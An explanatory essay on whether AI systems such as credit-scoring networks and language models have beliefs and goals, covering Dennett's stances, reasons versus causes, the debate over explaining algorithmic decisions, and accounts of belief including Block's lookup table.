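# Do AI systems have beliefs and goals that can explain their decisions?

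## Three levels at which behaviour can be explained

People usually explain a decision by citing what the decider believed and wanted. For example, a doctor might order a scan because she suspects a fracture and wants to rule it out. Software now takes part in many decisions that people used to make alone, including those on credit, parole and medical diagnosis, and philosophers disagree about whether its behaviour can be explained in the same way. Some think it can, and that such an explanation is often all that a person affected by the decision needs. Others reply that current AI systems have no beliefs or wants. The dispute is partly about what it takes to have a belief, an old question in the philosophy of mind, and partly about the ethics and law of decision-making.

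Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. She already owes £20,000, has missed two repayments in the past year and started her present job four months ago. The bank feeds these facts, with several dozen others, into a neural network, which returns 0.31, an estimate of the probability that she would fail to repay. The bank refuses every application that scores above 0.20, so it refuses hers, and she asks why. At another bank, which doesn't use such software, a loan officer reads the same file and also refuses her application, and she asks the officer why.

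### Algorithms, trained networks and language models

An algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure that turns an input into an output by steps definite enough to follow without judgement. A programmer could write a lending algorithm by hand, with a rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed more than one repayment".

The bank's network, by contrast, came from *machine learning*, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from a large body of data. In supervised learning, the kind the bank used, people supply examples that pair each input with the correct output. Here the examples are old loan files, each labelled with whether the borrower repaid. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training starts from more or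 less random weights. A program runs the old files through the network, compares the outputs with what the borrowers did, and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. After many rounds, the bank freezes the weights and uses the network on new applicants. Nobody wrote the network's lending rule, which is whatever the weights together compute.

Reading that rule off the weights is hard because the effect of one fact about an applicant can depend on the others. In a linear model it doesn't. The model gives each fact one weight and adds up the results, so a missed repayment raises the score by the same amount for everybody, and anyone can look that amount up. Suppose instead that a single unit of a network computes 2*m* + *d* − 5, where *m* is the number of missed repayments and *d* is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of pounds, and outputs the result if it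 is positive and zero otherwise. For the woman in the example, the unit outputs 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. Without her missed repayments it would output 0, so they count against her. For someone with the same two missed repayments but a debt of £5,000, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0, as it would without the missed repayments. The weight on missed repayments is 2 in both cases, so a reader can't work out how much they matter from the weight without knowing the rest of the file.

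That is one unit, and its output feeds others that behave in the same way. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, mentions a network for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend that has 80 inputs and three inner layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. It is tiny by present standards but still has more than 1,300 weights. Zerilli points out that someone with access to the model could in principle follow every multiplication. However, the arithmetic does not explain what each part contributes to the result. A very long linear model may also be too long to remember, but a reader can at least inspect it piece by piece.

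A language model is also a neural network, commonly with billions of weights, and is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text from the text before it. Developers then train it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds usefully to questions and instructions. The bank's network can return only a number, but a language model in the same job could write the refusal letter, which might contain the words "we believe that the repayments would be beyond your means". Those words have the form of an explanation by belief, and the model generates them by the same process it would use to write a recipe.

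### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. They can also be used to explain what it has done.

The *physical stance* explains a thing's behaviour by its physical constitution and the laws of physics. It would explain the network's refusal by tracing electric charges through a server's transistors until the bits that stand for 0.31 appeared in its memory. It would explain the officer's refusal by tracing ions across the membranes of her nerve cells until the muscles of her hand moved the pen. Dennett thought that such an explanation would work in principle for a chess-playing computer but would be pointless in practice. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks. If floodwater has got into the server room, we cannot predict what the network will do next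 from how it should behave.

Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction no longer holds if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, because the design covers only what a working clock does. A design can also be described in more or less detail. One can describe the bank's system as a device that scores applicants and rejects those above a limit, or describe its layers and weights, or its machine code. At any level of detail, the explanation given to the applicant refers to inputs, functions and training and doesn't mention beliefs.

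Living things have a design in this sense too, since natural selection has shaped hearts and kidneys to do particular jobs. A design-stance explanation of the loan officer would describe how her memory brings up similar cases, how much of a file she can attend to at once, and what habits she picked up in training. Psychologists know something about all of this, but not nearly enough to derive a particular refusal from it.

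In Dennett's *intentional stance*, we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. By default, we assume it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. We can also attribute false beliefs to it, but we have to explain how each one arose.

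This is how people explain the loan officer's decision. She believed that the applicant had missed two repayments and owed £20,000, and that people in that position often default. She wanted to avoid lending money that her bank would not get back. Given those beliefs and that goal, refusing the loan was sensible.

One can write the same sentences about the network, as Zerilli does for a network that scores prisoners who are up for parole. The inputs serve as its beliefs about the particular prisoner, the generalisations it learned in training serve as its beliefs about prisoners in general, and its goal is to assign a risk score. Similarly, the bank's network "believes" that this applicant has missed two repayments and that recent missed repayments together with heavy debt are associated with default, and its goal is to score applicants by risk. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the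 role in predicting a machine that a belief plays in predicting a person, and does not claim that machines literally have beliefs.

Dennett remarks that a chess computer's opponent will take the intentional stance towards it, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance, and that one person can switch among them without inconsistency. A stance is adopted by an observer, and Dennett is willing to adopt the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. The claim that a system has an *intentional level*, however, is about the system, and means that beliefs, desires and goals explain its behaviour. It is disputed how much more this requires than successful prediction, and Dennett holds that it requires nothing more.

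### Beliefs, desires and what they are about

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) uses "belief" to mean the attitude of regarding something as true. The word does not imply hesitation here, as it does in "I believe so", and believing something does not require thinking about it consciously. According to the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of a person's enormous number of beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once. The loan officer still believes that banks charge interest while she is thinking about lunch.

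A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case, and a goal is an outcome that behaviour aims at. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs from desires by what it takes for each to succeed. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. So a desire that does not match the world is unfulfilled rather than mistaken.

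The bank wants to limit its losses, and the training program reduces a measure of error, but neither fact settles whether the finished network has a goal of its own. Zerilli uses the word "goal" for both a thermostat and a network that assigns risk scores. He concedes that the network's goal seems less substantial, because a thermostat pushes the room back to the set temperature whenever something disturbs it, while the network just reproduces the kind of response its makers trained it on.

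Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, which we can report by naming a person, an attitude and a clause beginning with "that". The officer believes that the loan would go unpaid, the applicant may fear that it would, and her rival for the same money may hope that it would. The *content* of each state is what follows the "that", so these three people have different attitudes with the same content.

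Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. If the officer doesn't know that the woman at her desk holds a certain account, she can believe that the account holder has missed two repayments without believing that the woman has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives an older example, in which someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet believes that Hesperus is shining but doesn't believe that Phosphorus is.

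Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, and the word goes back to a Latin verb that suggests aiming. It has misled many readers because it sounds as if it means doing things on purpose. An intention to refuse a loan has intentionality, but so does the officer's belief about the missed repayments, though she does not intend anything by having it. Fears, memories and hopes also have intentionality, as do words and pictures when people use them to convey what they think. Dennett capitalised the word in 1971 to distinguish it from intending. An explanation at the intentional level therefore cites states with content, whether or not anybody planned the result.

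### Reasons and causes

When the applicant asks "why?", the answer can give causes or reasons. A cause of the refusal is anything that helped to bring it about. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, or that somebody takes to count in its favour. If the officer had slept badly and was short of patience, that may well have been a cause of the refusal, but it was not her reason, because she would hardly have thought it counted in favour of refusing.

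Reasons can be further divided into normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce obesity in children is a *normative* reason for it, because it counts in favour of the tax whatever the minister thinks. If she introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, that is her *motivating* reason, the consideration for which she acted, and it does not justify the tax. Similarly, a loan officer might correctly turn down an applicant who could not have repaid, but do it for a bad reason, such as disliking her accent.

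The notions differ further when someone is mistaken. Suppose that the two missed repayments belong to another customer with the same name. The supposed fact that this applicant had missed them moved the officer to refuse. Because it was false, it could not have counted in favour of refusing. The refusal is instead explained by the fact that the officer believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place.

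Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasons are a kind of cause. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting is a desire paired with a belief, and that the pair causes the action. One argument for his view is that people can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. If the officer knew about both the debt and the new job but refused because of the debt alone, something must make the debt the reason she acted on, and causation is a natural candidate. Critics reply that the officer was thinking about debts and repayments, and hardly at all about her own mental states, so her reason must be *what* she believed and not her believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority now share Davidson's view that reasons are mental states.

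This dispute makes little difference for the bank's network, because a system without beliefs has no motivating reasons on Davidson's account or on most rival accounts. For Davidson, the belief is part of the reason, while most rival accounts hold that an agent must believe a consideration in order to act on it. There may still be good normative reasons for the system's output, since those depend on the applicant's finances and on what counts as prudent or fair lending.

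### Two questions that the loan case separates

The first question in dispute is whether current AI systems have an intentional level. The second is what explanation an applicant, a court or a regulator may demand if AI systems have no such level. People easily confuse the two because "the network has no reasons" sounds like an answer to "what does the bank have to tell the applicant?"

Suppose two people agree that the network has no beliefs or goals. One concludes that the bank should stop using it, because a refused applicant deserves the decider's reasons and the network has none. The other thinks the bank can meet its obligation by explaining the decision from the design stance. For example, it could tell the applicant that with no missed repayments, her score would have been 0.16 and she would have got the loan. This explanation describes how the network's outputs depend on its inputs,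 and it is true whether or not the network believes anything. She could also ask the bank's managers why they set the cutoff at 0.20, since they certainly had reasons.

Conversely, someone convinced that the network does have beliefs about borrowers might still insist on seeing the training data, to check whether it included enough people in new jobs for the score to mean much in this woman's case. A list of the network's beliefs about her wouldn't show that. The human officer has beliefs and reasons if anyone does, but a bank that suspected the officer of prejudice would still check several hundred of her old files before accepting her explanation for the refusal.

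## The proposal to explain algorithmic decisions by reasons

When a loan officer refuses an application, she explains the decision in a sentence or two about the applicant's debts and missed repayments. The applicant can then judge whether there are grounds for complaint, without knowing what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that an explanation of the same form should be enough when an algorithm makes the decision.

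Zerilli and colleagues were responding to official bodies that wanted fuller explanations. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be deployed unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues agree that people should have some right to an explanation, but they think that demands like this one apply a *double standard* by asking for more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers in similar cases.

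### The argument from practical reason

The argument starts from *practical reason*, the reasoning people use to justify what they do, as opposed to what they believe. Someone deciding whether to marry or change career may think about it for months, but will probably explain the choice afterwards in a few sentences and name one factor, out of three or four, that mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues hold that officials use practical reason too. A council that debates adding fluoride to the town's water, or a board that hears a parole case, also starts from beliefs and desires and ends with an action. "I don't like Auckland" is a good reason for not moving there, but an official could not justify a public decision that way. They hold that personal and official reasoning differ in content but have the same form.

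Their next premise is that people justify actions at the intentional level. They give the example of Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she had an expensive week and is saving to buy a home. A list of her brain states would not help anyone, including Mary, understand why she stayed in. People who ask about her evening usually want to know why she stayed in *rather than* going out, and they expect only the main considerations. The philosopher Paul Grice thought that speakers should say only what they believe and only what is necessary and relevant. Most of a design-level account of Mary would be unnecessary and irrelevant, and as far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to provide one.

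The last premise is that algorithms such as those for predicting reoffending support or replace practical reasoning that people used to do. They should therefore meet the standard for practical reasoning, and no higher one. In practice, regulators should prefer explanations that resemble Mary's to explanations of what goes on inside the network. Zerilli and colleagues allow that stricter rules for algorithms would probably be right if algorithms became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also think that decisions with more at stake call for closer checks, whether a person or an algorithm makes them.

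Martin Justin, in a chapter of *Beyond Algorithms* (2025, edited by Vojko Strahovnik and Jonas Miklavčič), doubts that the comparison between private and official decisions works. He points out that a decision to eat out can hardly harm other people, while a refusal of parole affects someone's most basic rights, so it is reasonable to ask for a more detailed explanation of the refusal. This seems right, but it is just as good a reason to ask a human parole board for more detail. It doesn't show that a machine's decision needs a different kind of explanation.

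The 2019 paper also contains a simpler argument, easily confused with the one from practical reason. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs it in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent. Support for the first includes evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives. Neither premise mentions beliefs or desires, so this argument could hold even if networks were proved to have neither. The argument from practical reason is more vulnerable to such a proof. It shows that reasons are enough to explain a decision when the decision-maker has them, but for a network we still need something to take the place of Mary's belief that she had an expensive week.

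### Brevity and prediction

Writing alone in 2022, Zerilli made a more cautious claim. He argued that in many cases an explanation with an intentional structure, or something close to one, tells us enough to assess a decision, provided the explanation also lets us track the system's behaviour.

The intentional structure keeps the explanation short. Suppose a council bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote and publish the images. Residents would learn much more if the council said that it wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so.

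Tracking means that someone who knows the explanation can predict what the system will do with other inputs, including new ones. If the bank says that it refused the applicant because of her missed repayments and heavy debt, we should be able to predict refusals for similar files. If people with similar files kept getting loans, the bank probably named the wrong factors. Zerilli wants the explanation to predict decisions significantly better than chance, though not perfectly, and at least as well as the reasons that human officials give. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict officials' decisions. An explanation must also do more than predict, because an exact copy of the bank's network would predict every score without helping the applicant understand why she was refused.

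He illustrates this with invented rules for a parole network. Suppose it has learned to class prisoners as high-risk if their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness and they are over 21, and to class those who have behaved well as low-risk. Someone who knows only these rules can predict how the network will class a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence was a 7. If one of the rules linked having a Hispanic background with high criminality, a prisoner's lawyer could also challenge the legality of the score without knowing anything else about the network.

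Zerilli also discusses a real network that researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used a program called LIME to find out which parts of an image affected the network's answer. They found that it relied on snow, because the wolves in its training photographs were usually standing in it. Zerilli restates the finding as reasoning in which the network believes that snow indicates a wolf, sees snow in the picture and concludes that the animal is a wolf. Snow isn't a feature of wolves, so this is a bad reason, and he thinks the explanation is enough to show that.

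Zerilli accepts that a short explanation by reasons is sometimes not enough. Engineers need a design-level explanation to repair or improve a system. Everyone needs one if the short explanation predicts badly. This can happen when many features contribute about equally to a result, since a short list would leave most of them out and a complete one would be too long to use. He suggests that very simple systems may also need to be explained in full, because what they do hardly resembles deciding. These systems are also the easiest to describe in full.

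A harder case arises when we know which correlation a system relies on but not what explains it. For example, a medical network might learn that pneumonia patients who have asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively, in which case it would be a mistake to worry less about them. A reviewer who knew only the network's "belief" could not tell whether its recommendation was sound. Inspecting the network's weights would not help either, because the missing fact is about how hospitals treat these patients. Zerilli adds that in some cases nobody knows what explains a correlation, and then even a rich explanation of the system may not be enough to tell whether its decision was justified.

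### Fabricated reasons and actual reasons

In Zerilli's view, an explanation may be highly idealised and need not match what happens inside the system, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. Many techniques for explaining networks work this way and produce a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a decision constructed afterwards, often with a second, simpler model.

Strahovnik, in his chapter of *Beyond Algorithms*, is less willing to accept this. He agrees that people and machines should meet the same standard of transparency unless they differ in some relevant way, and he finds no such difference. But he thinks the case against a double standard relies on too pessimistic a picture of people, in which we judge by intuition and make up our reasons later. He prefers chromatic rationalism, the view that many of the considerations that shape a judgement do so without becoming conscious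 at the time. Someone who gives reasons afterwards can therefore be describing at least some of what really moved them.

He then applies the distinction to a bank that uses a neural network for credit decisions. An analyst could run a sample of invented borrowers through the network and look for rules that reproduce its decisions. Strahovnik calls this a fabrication of reasons. To find the actual reasons, he says, she would have to examine the last few units of the network and explain what triggers each of them. So he keeps the single standard and asks for more than Zerilli and colleagues do. He does not deny that the network has reasons, but he looks for them in its units, which we would ordinarily describe from the design stance.

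### Four ways to explain an insurance price

Zerilli and colleagues illustrate their proposal with four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues drew in 2018 from research on interpretable models and from legal commentary on European data protection law. In the examples, an insurer has used a model to predict a driver's chances of having an accident, and the driver has not qualified for the cheapest price tier.

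| Style | What the insurer tells the driver |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Her age and her driving experience each strongly lowered her predicted chance of an accident (three minus signs), and keeping to the speed limit lowered it slightly (one minus sign). Her night trips raised it (two plus signs), and so did her monthly mileage (one plus sign). |
| Demographic | The cheapest tier went to 31% of drivers aged 30–39, 35% of drivers with 17 years' experience, 26% of those who regularly travel at night and 15% of those who had been in one accident that was not their fault. |
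| Case-based | A previous customer, Claire, was 38, had 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month, occasionally exceeded the speed limit and made 25% of her trips at night. She was involved in one accident in the following year. |
| Sensitivity | The driver would have qualified if 10% or less of her driving had taken place at night, or if she had averaged 700 miles a month or less. |

Zerilli and colleagues say that all four styles convey information at the intentional level, especially the statements about input influence and sensitivity. They compare a list of weighted factors to the remarks a judge makes when passing sentence.

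However, none of the four statements mentions a belief or a goal. They are complete as they are, though we could easily add that the model believes night driving is dangerous and has the goal of estimating risk. Suppose that post office scales weigh a parcel and print a label for £6. If the clerk says that the postage would have been £4 for a parcel under two kilograms, she has given a sensitivity-based explanation. It is true and useful, and it doesn't commit her to any view about what the scales believe. The insurer's statement about night driving has the same form. It explains how the system works by describing how an output depends on an input.

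Statements about what would have made a difference also fail to separate reasons from other causes. It may be true that the loan officer would have approved the loan if she had slept better, or if the applicant had not missed repayments, but only the missed repayments were her reason for refusing. We can tell the two apart because she has beliefs and treats only some considerations as relevant to the loan. We know that snow changed the wolf network's output, but we can say that the network took snow as *evidence* of a wolf only if we have already decided that it can take things as evidence.

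The word "weight" makes neural networks sound more like judges than they are. A judge who gives weight to a guilty plea treats it as a reason for a lighter sentence, whereas a weight in a neural network is just a multiplier. The insurer's plus and minus signs differ from both, since they estimate how much each factor moved this driver's result. The estimate may hold only for cases similar to hers, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Zerilli concedes in a note that the "beliefs" we recover from individual decisions may not hold more generally, and may contradict the same system's other beliefs.

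The demographic figures are even further from a statement of reasons. They show only how often people who resemble the driver in one respect got the cheapest tier. The figure for regular night drivers is 26%, but a model that ignores night driving altogether could produce the same figure if those drivers also tend to cover more miles. Claire's case has a similar defect, because the driver can't tell from it which of her similarities to Claire mattered.

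### What takes the place of a belief

Zerilli and colleagues try to avoid saying what beliefs are. They note that philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires are real, and that future science might reject them as we now reject the evil spirits that people once blamed for mental illness. For now, they treat beliefs and desires as useful schemes for summarising very complicated events in the brain. If explaining a human decision by reasons only means using such a scheme, a useful scheme for summarising a network could provide the same kind of explanation.

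But a summary can predict well and still name the wrong factor. In Zerilli's own example, a model scores prisoners by their criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, but race is not an input. Someone might explain a prisoner's high score by his race, and this explanation might predict other scores accurately. Zerilli thinks it would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would pick up a real correlation that is partly due to discrimination. But for a prisoner who wants to appeal, it matters a great deal whether the model used his race or his criminal record. If a reason has to be something that actually moved the decider, as a motivating reason does, then the explanation by race is false.

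The 2019 paper runs into a different difficulty when it says that "the syntactic elements of high-level programming languages" will normally replace beliefs and desires as such in a computer. These elements are the variables, conditions and commands that a programmer types. But code describes how the machine works, and Zerilli and colleagues themselves assign the study of *low-level* programming languages to the design stance. High-level code is easier to read, since a programmer can call a variable "missed repayments" instead of giving its address in memory, but it still describes the machine's steps rather than its beliefs.

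It is also hard to see how the answer could apply to neural networks, the systems the paper sets out to defend. A hand-written lending program contains rules about borrowers, and we could reasonably call those rules its policy. The code for the bank's network mostly specifies arithmetic, and much the same code could run a network that recognises dogs. Whatever the bank's network learned about borrowers is in its weights, and a programming language has no terms for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue further that some networks combine their inputs into features that match no ordinary concept, so we could not say what the corresponding belief was about.

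One response is to drop the intentional level. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, also start from Dennett but choose the design stance. They want an algorithm's makers to explain it as a product that serves particular goals, and to publish a measure of how far it achieves them. They argue that explanations of what would have changed the outcome oversimplify the system and may mislead the public about it. In the loan case, the goals would belong to the bank, so nobody would need to settle whether the network had goals of its own.

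Zerilli prefers to loosen the requirement. In the 2022 paper, he says that something approximating an intentional structure is enough. He later goes further and allows that explanations that don't mention beliefs or goals may also be enough. People have long explained linear models without such words, and in the 1980s researchers studied early neural networks by interfering with parts of them to see what would happen. He considers it crucial that the explanation be brief and predict accurately.

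This keeps most of the practical advice. The bank can still tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed repayments, and she can dispute whether they are a fair ground for refusal. But it gives up part of the 2019 argument, which was that algorithms should explain their decisions by reasons because reasons are what justify a decision. If a short, accurate description of inputs and outputs would do equally well, reasons are just a convenient format for the explanation, and a bank could leave them out.

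The more recent *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, claiming that we may need to view an AI system as a goal-directed agent to explain its performance at all. A system can be correctly described both as an algorithm and as an agent, just as people can have intentions even though their brains are made of neurons. Software engineers also have to describe computers at a higher level than their circuits. This is a good answer to the objection that a network cannot have beliefs because it is only arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the correct higher-level description involves beliefs. We also understand a spreadsheet better as an application than as a pattern of voltages, and its users don't need to attribute goals to it.

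### The objection that algorithms have no intentional level

If current algorithms have no beliefs or goals, nobody can meet a demand to disclose them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) raises this problem for Zerilli and colleagues. It describes a hiring committee whose members can explain their choice by their beliefs and their goal of getting the right candidate. Holding AI to the same standard would require only limited access to a system's workings, but it is difficult to say which part. According to the paper, asking for transparency at the intentional level, the level of beliefs and goals, probably won't work because many people maintain that current algorithms don't have one. It cites Roger Penrose (1989), Hubert Dreyfus (1992) and Jerome Wakefield (2003) for this view.

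The remark reports what others think, while *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* bases its own case for transparency on the threat that opaque decisions pose to people's autonomy. The three writers also make different claims. Penrose argued that human understanding is not computation, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not act from a store of beliefs and rules. Wakefield questioned whether running a program could give its symbols a determinate meaning. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The most recent of the works is from 2003, so further argument is needed to show that they apply to the networks banks use now.

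Each of the three claims raises a different problem for the proposal. If Penrose is right, the network does not understand anything about the applicant, however accurate its scores are. If Dreyfus is right, human explanations are in doubt too, because an experienced loan officer may not have worked from the beliefs she cites when the applicant asks her to explain a decision. If Wakefield is right, we might predict the network's output very well by saying that it believes the applicant missed two repayments, but there could still be no fact about whether the network's state concerns missed repayments or something else that always accompanies them.

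## What it takes to have beliefs and goals

Whether the bank's network has beliefs about an applicant depends on what it takes to have a belief. According to the *instrumental account*, a system has beliefs and goals if we can predict it well by assuming that it does. The *real-patterns account* adds that the assumption must capture a regularity in the system's behaviour that we would otherwise miss. The *representational account* requires the system to have internal states that stand for things and affect its behaviour because of what they stand for.

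All three accounts imply that the loan officer has beliefs. To see where the accounts differ, we can apply them to five machines. The first is a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The second is a chess program that searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest rating. The third is a giant lookup table that holds a ready-made reply to anything a person could type in an hour's conversation, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The fourth is the bank's network. The fifth is a *language-model agent*, a language model that another program runs in a loop so that it can use tools such as email, read the results and try again until it finishes a task. The bank could use such an agent to collect missing payslips, and the agent might email the applicant, look up her employer and write to the payroll office.

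### Belief as a tool for prediction

In 1971 Dennett wrote that it was a mistake to worry about whether chess computers *really* have beliefs, because his definition of an intentional system requires only that people can explain and predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent who refuses to think of the computer in this way will probably lose. We could call the ascribed states "belief-analogues" instead and would still predict the same moves.

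When we take the intentional stance towards a system, we also assume that it can use the information we credit it with. Dennett thinks that a man who owns an English encyclopaedia but can't read English possesses its information only in too weak a sense.

Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* gives a more recent example of predicting a program in this way. When Lee Sedol played Go against the program AlphaGo, he couldn't predict its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do. Bridewell says that nothing inside AlphaGo is structured like a belief or a desire, but that this was irrelevant to Lee's predictions.

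All five systems pass if the predictions only have to be better than chance. The thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, as it would if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. The bank's network gives high scores to people who have missed repayments, as it would if it wanted to rank applicants by risk. If the payslip agent's first email bounces, we can predict that it will look for another address.

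We could set a higher standard by requiring that no other method of prediction be practical. The thermostat then fails, since anyone who knows its two switching temperatures can predict it perfectly. But whether the other systems pass depends on who is predicting them. Dennett accepts this, and says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. The bank's network might therefore have beliefs for the applicant but not for an engineer with a copy of the weights. This is awkward if the applicant wants to know why *the network* gave her a high score, because the answer shouldn't change when she learns more about software.

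### Patterns that nobody has to notice

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made his account of belief less dependent on the observer. He describes a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. We could send the picture dot by dot, which would take 900 bits, or we could send the rule and a list of any stray dots. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so twenty stray dots would add about 200 bits, and the message would still be much shorter than 900 bits. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

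The same data can contain several real patterns. One person may predict the next dot with a simple rule that often fails, and another with a complicated rule that fails less often. If both allow for their errors when they bet on their predictions, both can make money, and Dennett thinks there may be no reason to say that only one has found the right pattern.

He then applies this to belief, using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of these cells, and such a computer could play chess. By one estimate, a pattern that contained such a computer and could copy itself would need about ten trillion cells and a screen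 three kilometres across.

Someone who knows only the rule for cells can predict the whole grid without error, but would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next chess move. Someone who realises that the grid is playing chess can often work out the move in her head. She will sometimes be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break it. She can also see that thousands of very different arrangements of cells are all attempts at checkmate, which a list of cells would not show.

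The thermostat's behaviour has a real pattern too, because "it wants the room to be at about 20 degrees" is much shorter than a record of every time it switched. But "on at 19, off at 21" is just as short and more accurate. Similarly, "it refuses people with missed repayments and heavy debt" summarises the bank's network as well as any sentence about what the network believes. All five systems pass the test if belief talk only has to be shorter than a complete record of what the system did. A stricter test requires belief talk to capture something that other short descriptions miss. The chess program seems to pass this test, while the thermostat fails it and the network probably does too.

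### States that carry content

According to Dennett's summary, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in someone's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. On this view, the structures are formulae in a "language of thought". Like a written sentence, each formula has a form as well as a meaning, and the form can have physical effects. Because forms and meanings correspond, the effects of a formula suit what it means. People make mistakes or behave oddly when something interferes with this process.

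So if the loan officer believes that the applicant missed two repayments, she must have a brain state with that content. The state must help to cause her refusal through the features that correspond to its content. We would also expect the same state to have other effects, such as helping to produce the answer "two" if a colleague asks how many repayments the applicant missed.

Dennett replies that orderly behaviour doesn't need an orderly process behind it. Very many small details can together produce sensible behaviour if natural selection or learning has favoured it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, but they aren't written anywhere in the bird.

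The representational account is harder to apply than the others because we have to look inside the system. A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The strip arguably represents the temperature, but it isn't a formula and only works the switch. An ordinary chess program is a better candidate, since it keeps a record of where each piece is and uses that record in all its calculations. Its method of rating positions plays something like the role of a desire. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is about chess in its own right or only because people interpret it that way, which is the dispute over original intentionality.

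The bank's network takes in a number for missed repayments, and this number affects the score. Its supposed belief that missed repayments predict default is harder to find, because whatever the network learned about this is spread over many weights. Whether a language-model agent has beliefs and goals depends on what researchers find when they examine its internal states.

### Block's lookup table

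To build Block's table, a team of programmers would list every conversation short enough to type in an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, since only a finite number of conversations are that short. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers could write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

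This machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays chess.

Block is writing about intelligence, meaning roughly thought or reason, but the example works for belief too. Suppose the machine says that it has just had soup, and later declines a sandwich, saying it isn't hungry. We could have predicted this by assuming that it believed it had eaten, so on the instrumental account it did believe that. It also did on the real-patterns account, since "what Aunt Bertha would say" is a far shorter description of the machine's replies than the list. On the representational account,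 the machine had no such belief. Its remarks about soup and hunger fit together because a programmer put them in the same conversation, not because a state representing that it had eaten produced both.

This is a serious problem for accounts based only on behaviour. Their defenders could accept that the table has beliefs, which is implausible, or they could look for a fault in its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* takes the second course and argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine would have trouble with questions about this week's news. Block answers that an intelligent person can be out of touch too, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years.

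Block also considers the objection that his argument would make every machine's intelligence that of its programmers. He replies that if people built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own. The table is different because people worked out all its replies in advance. The bank's network produces scores that nobody worked out beforehand, so Block's complaint about the table doesn't apply to it.

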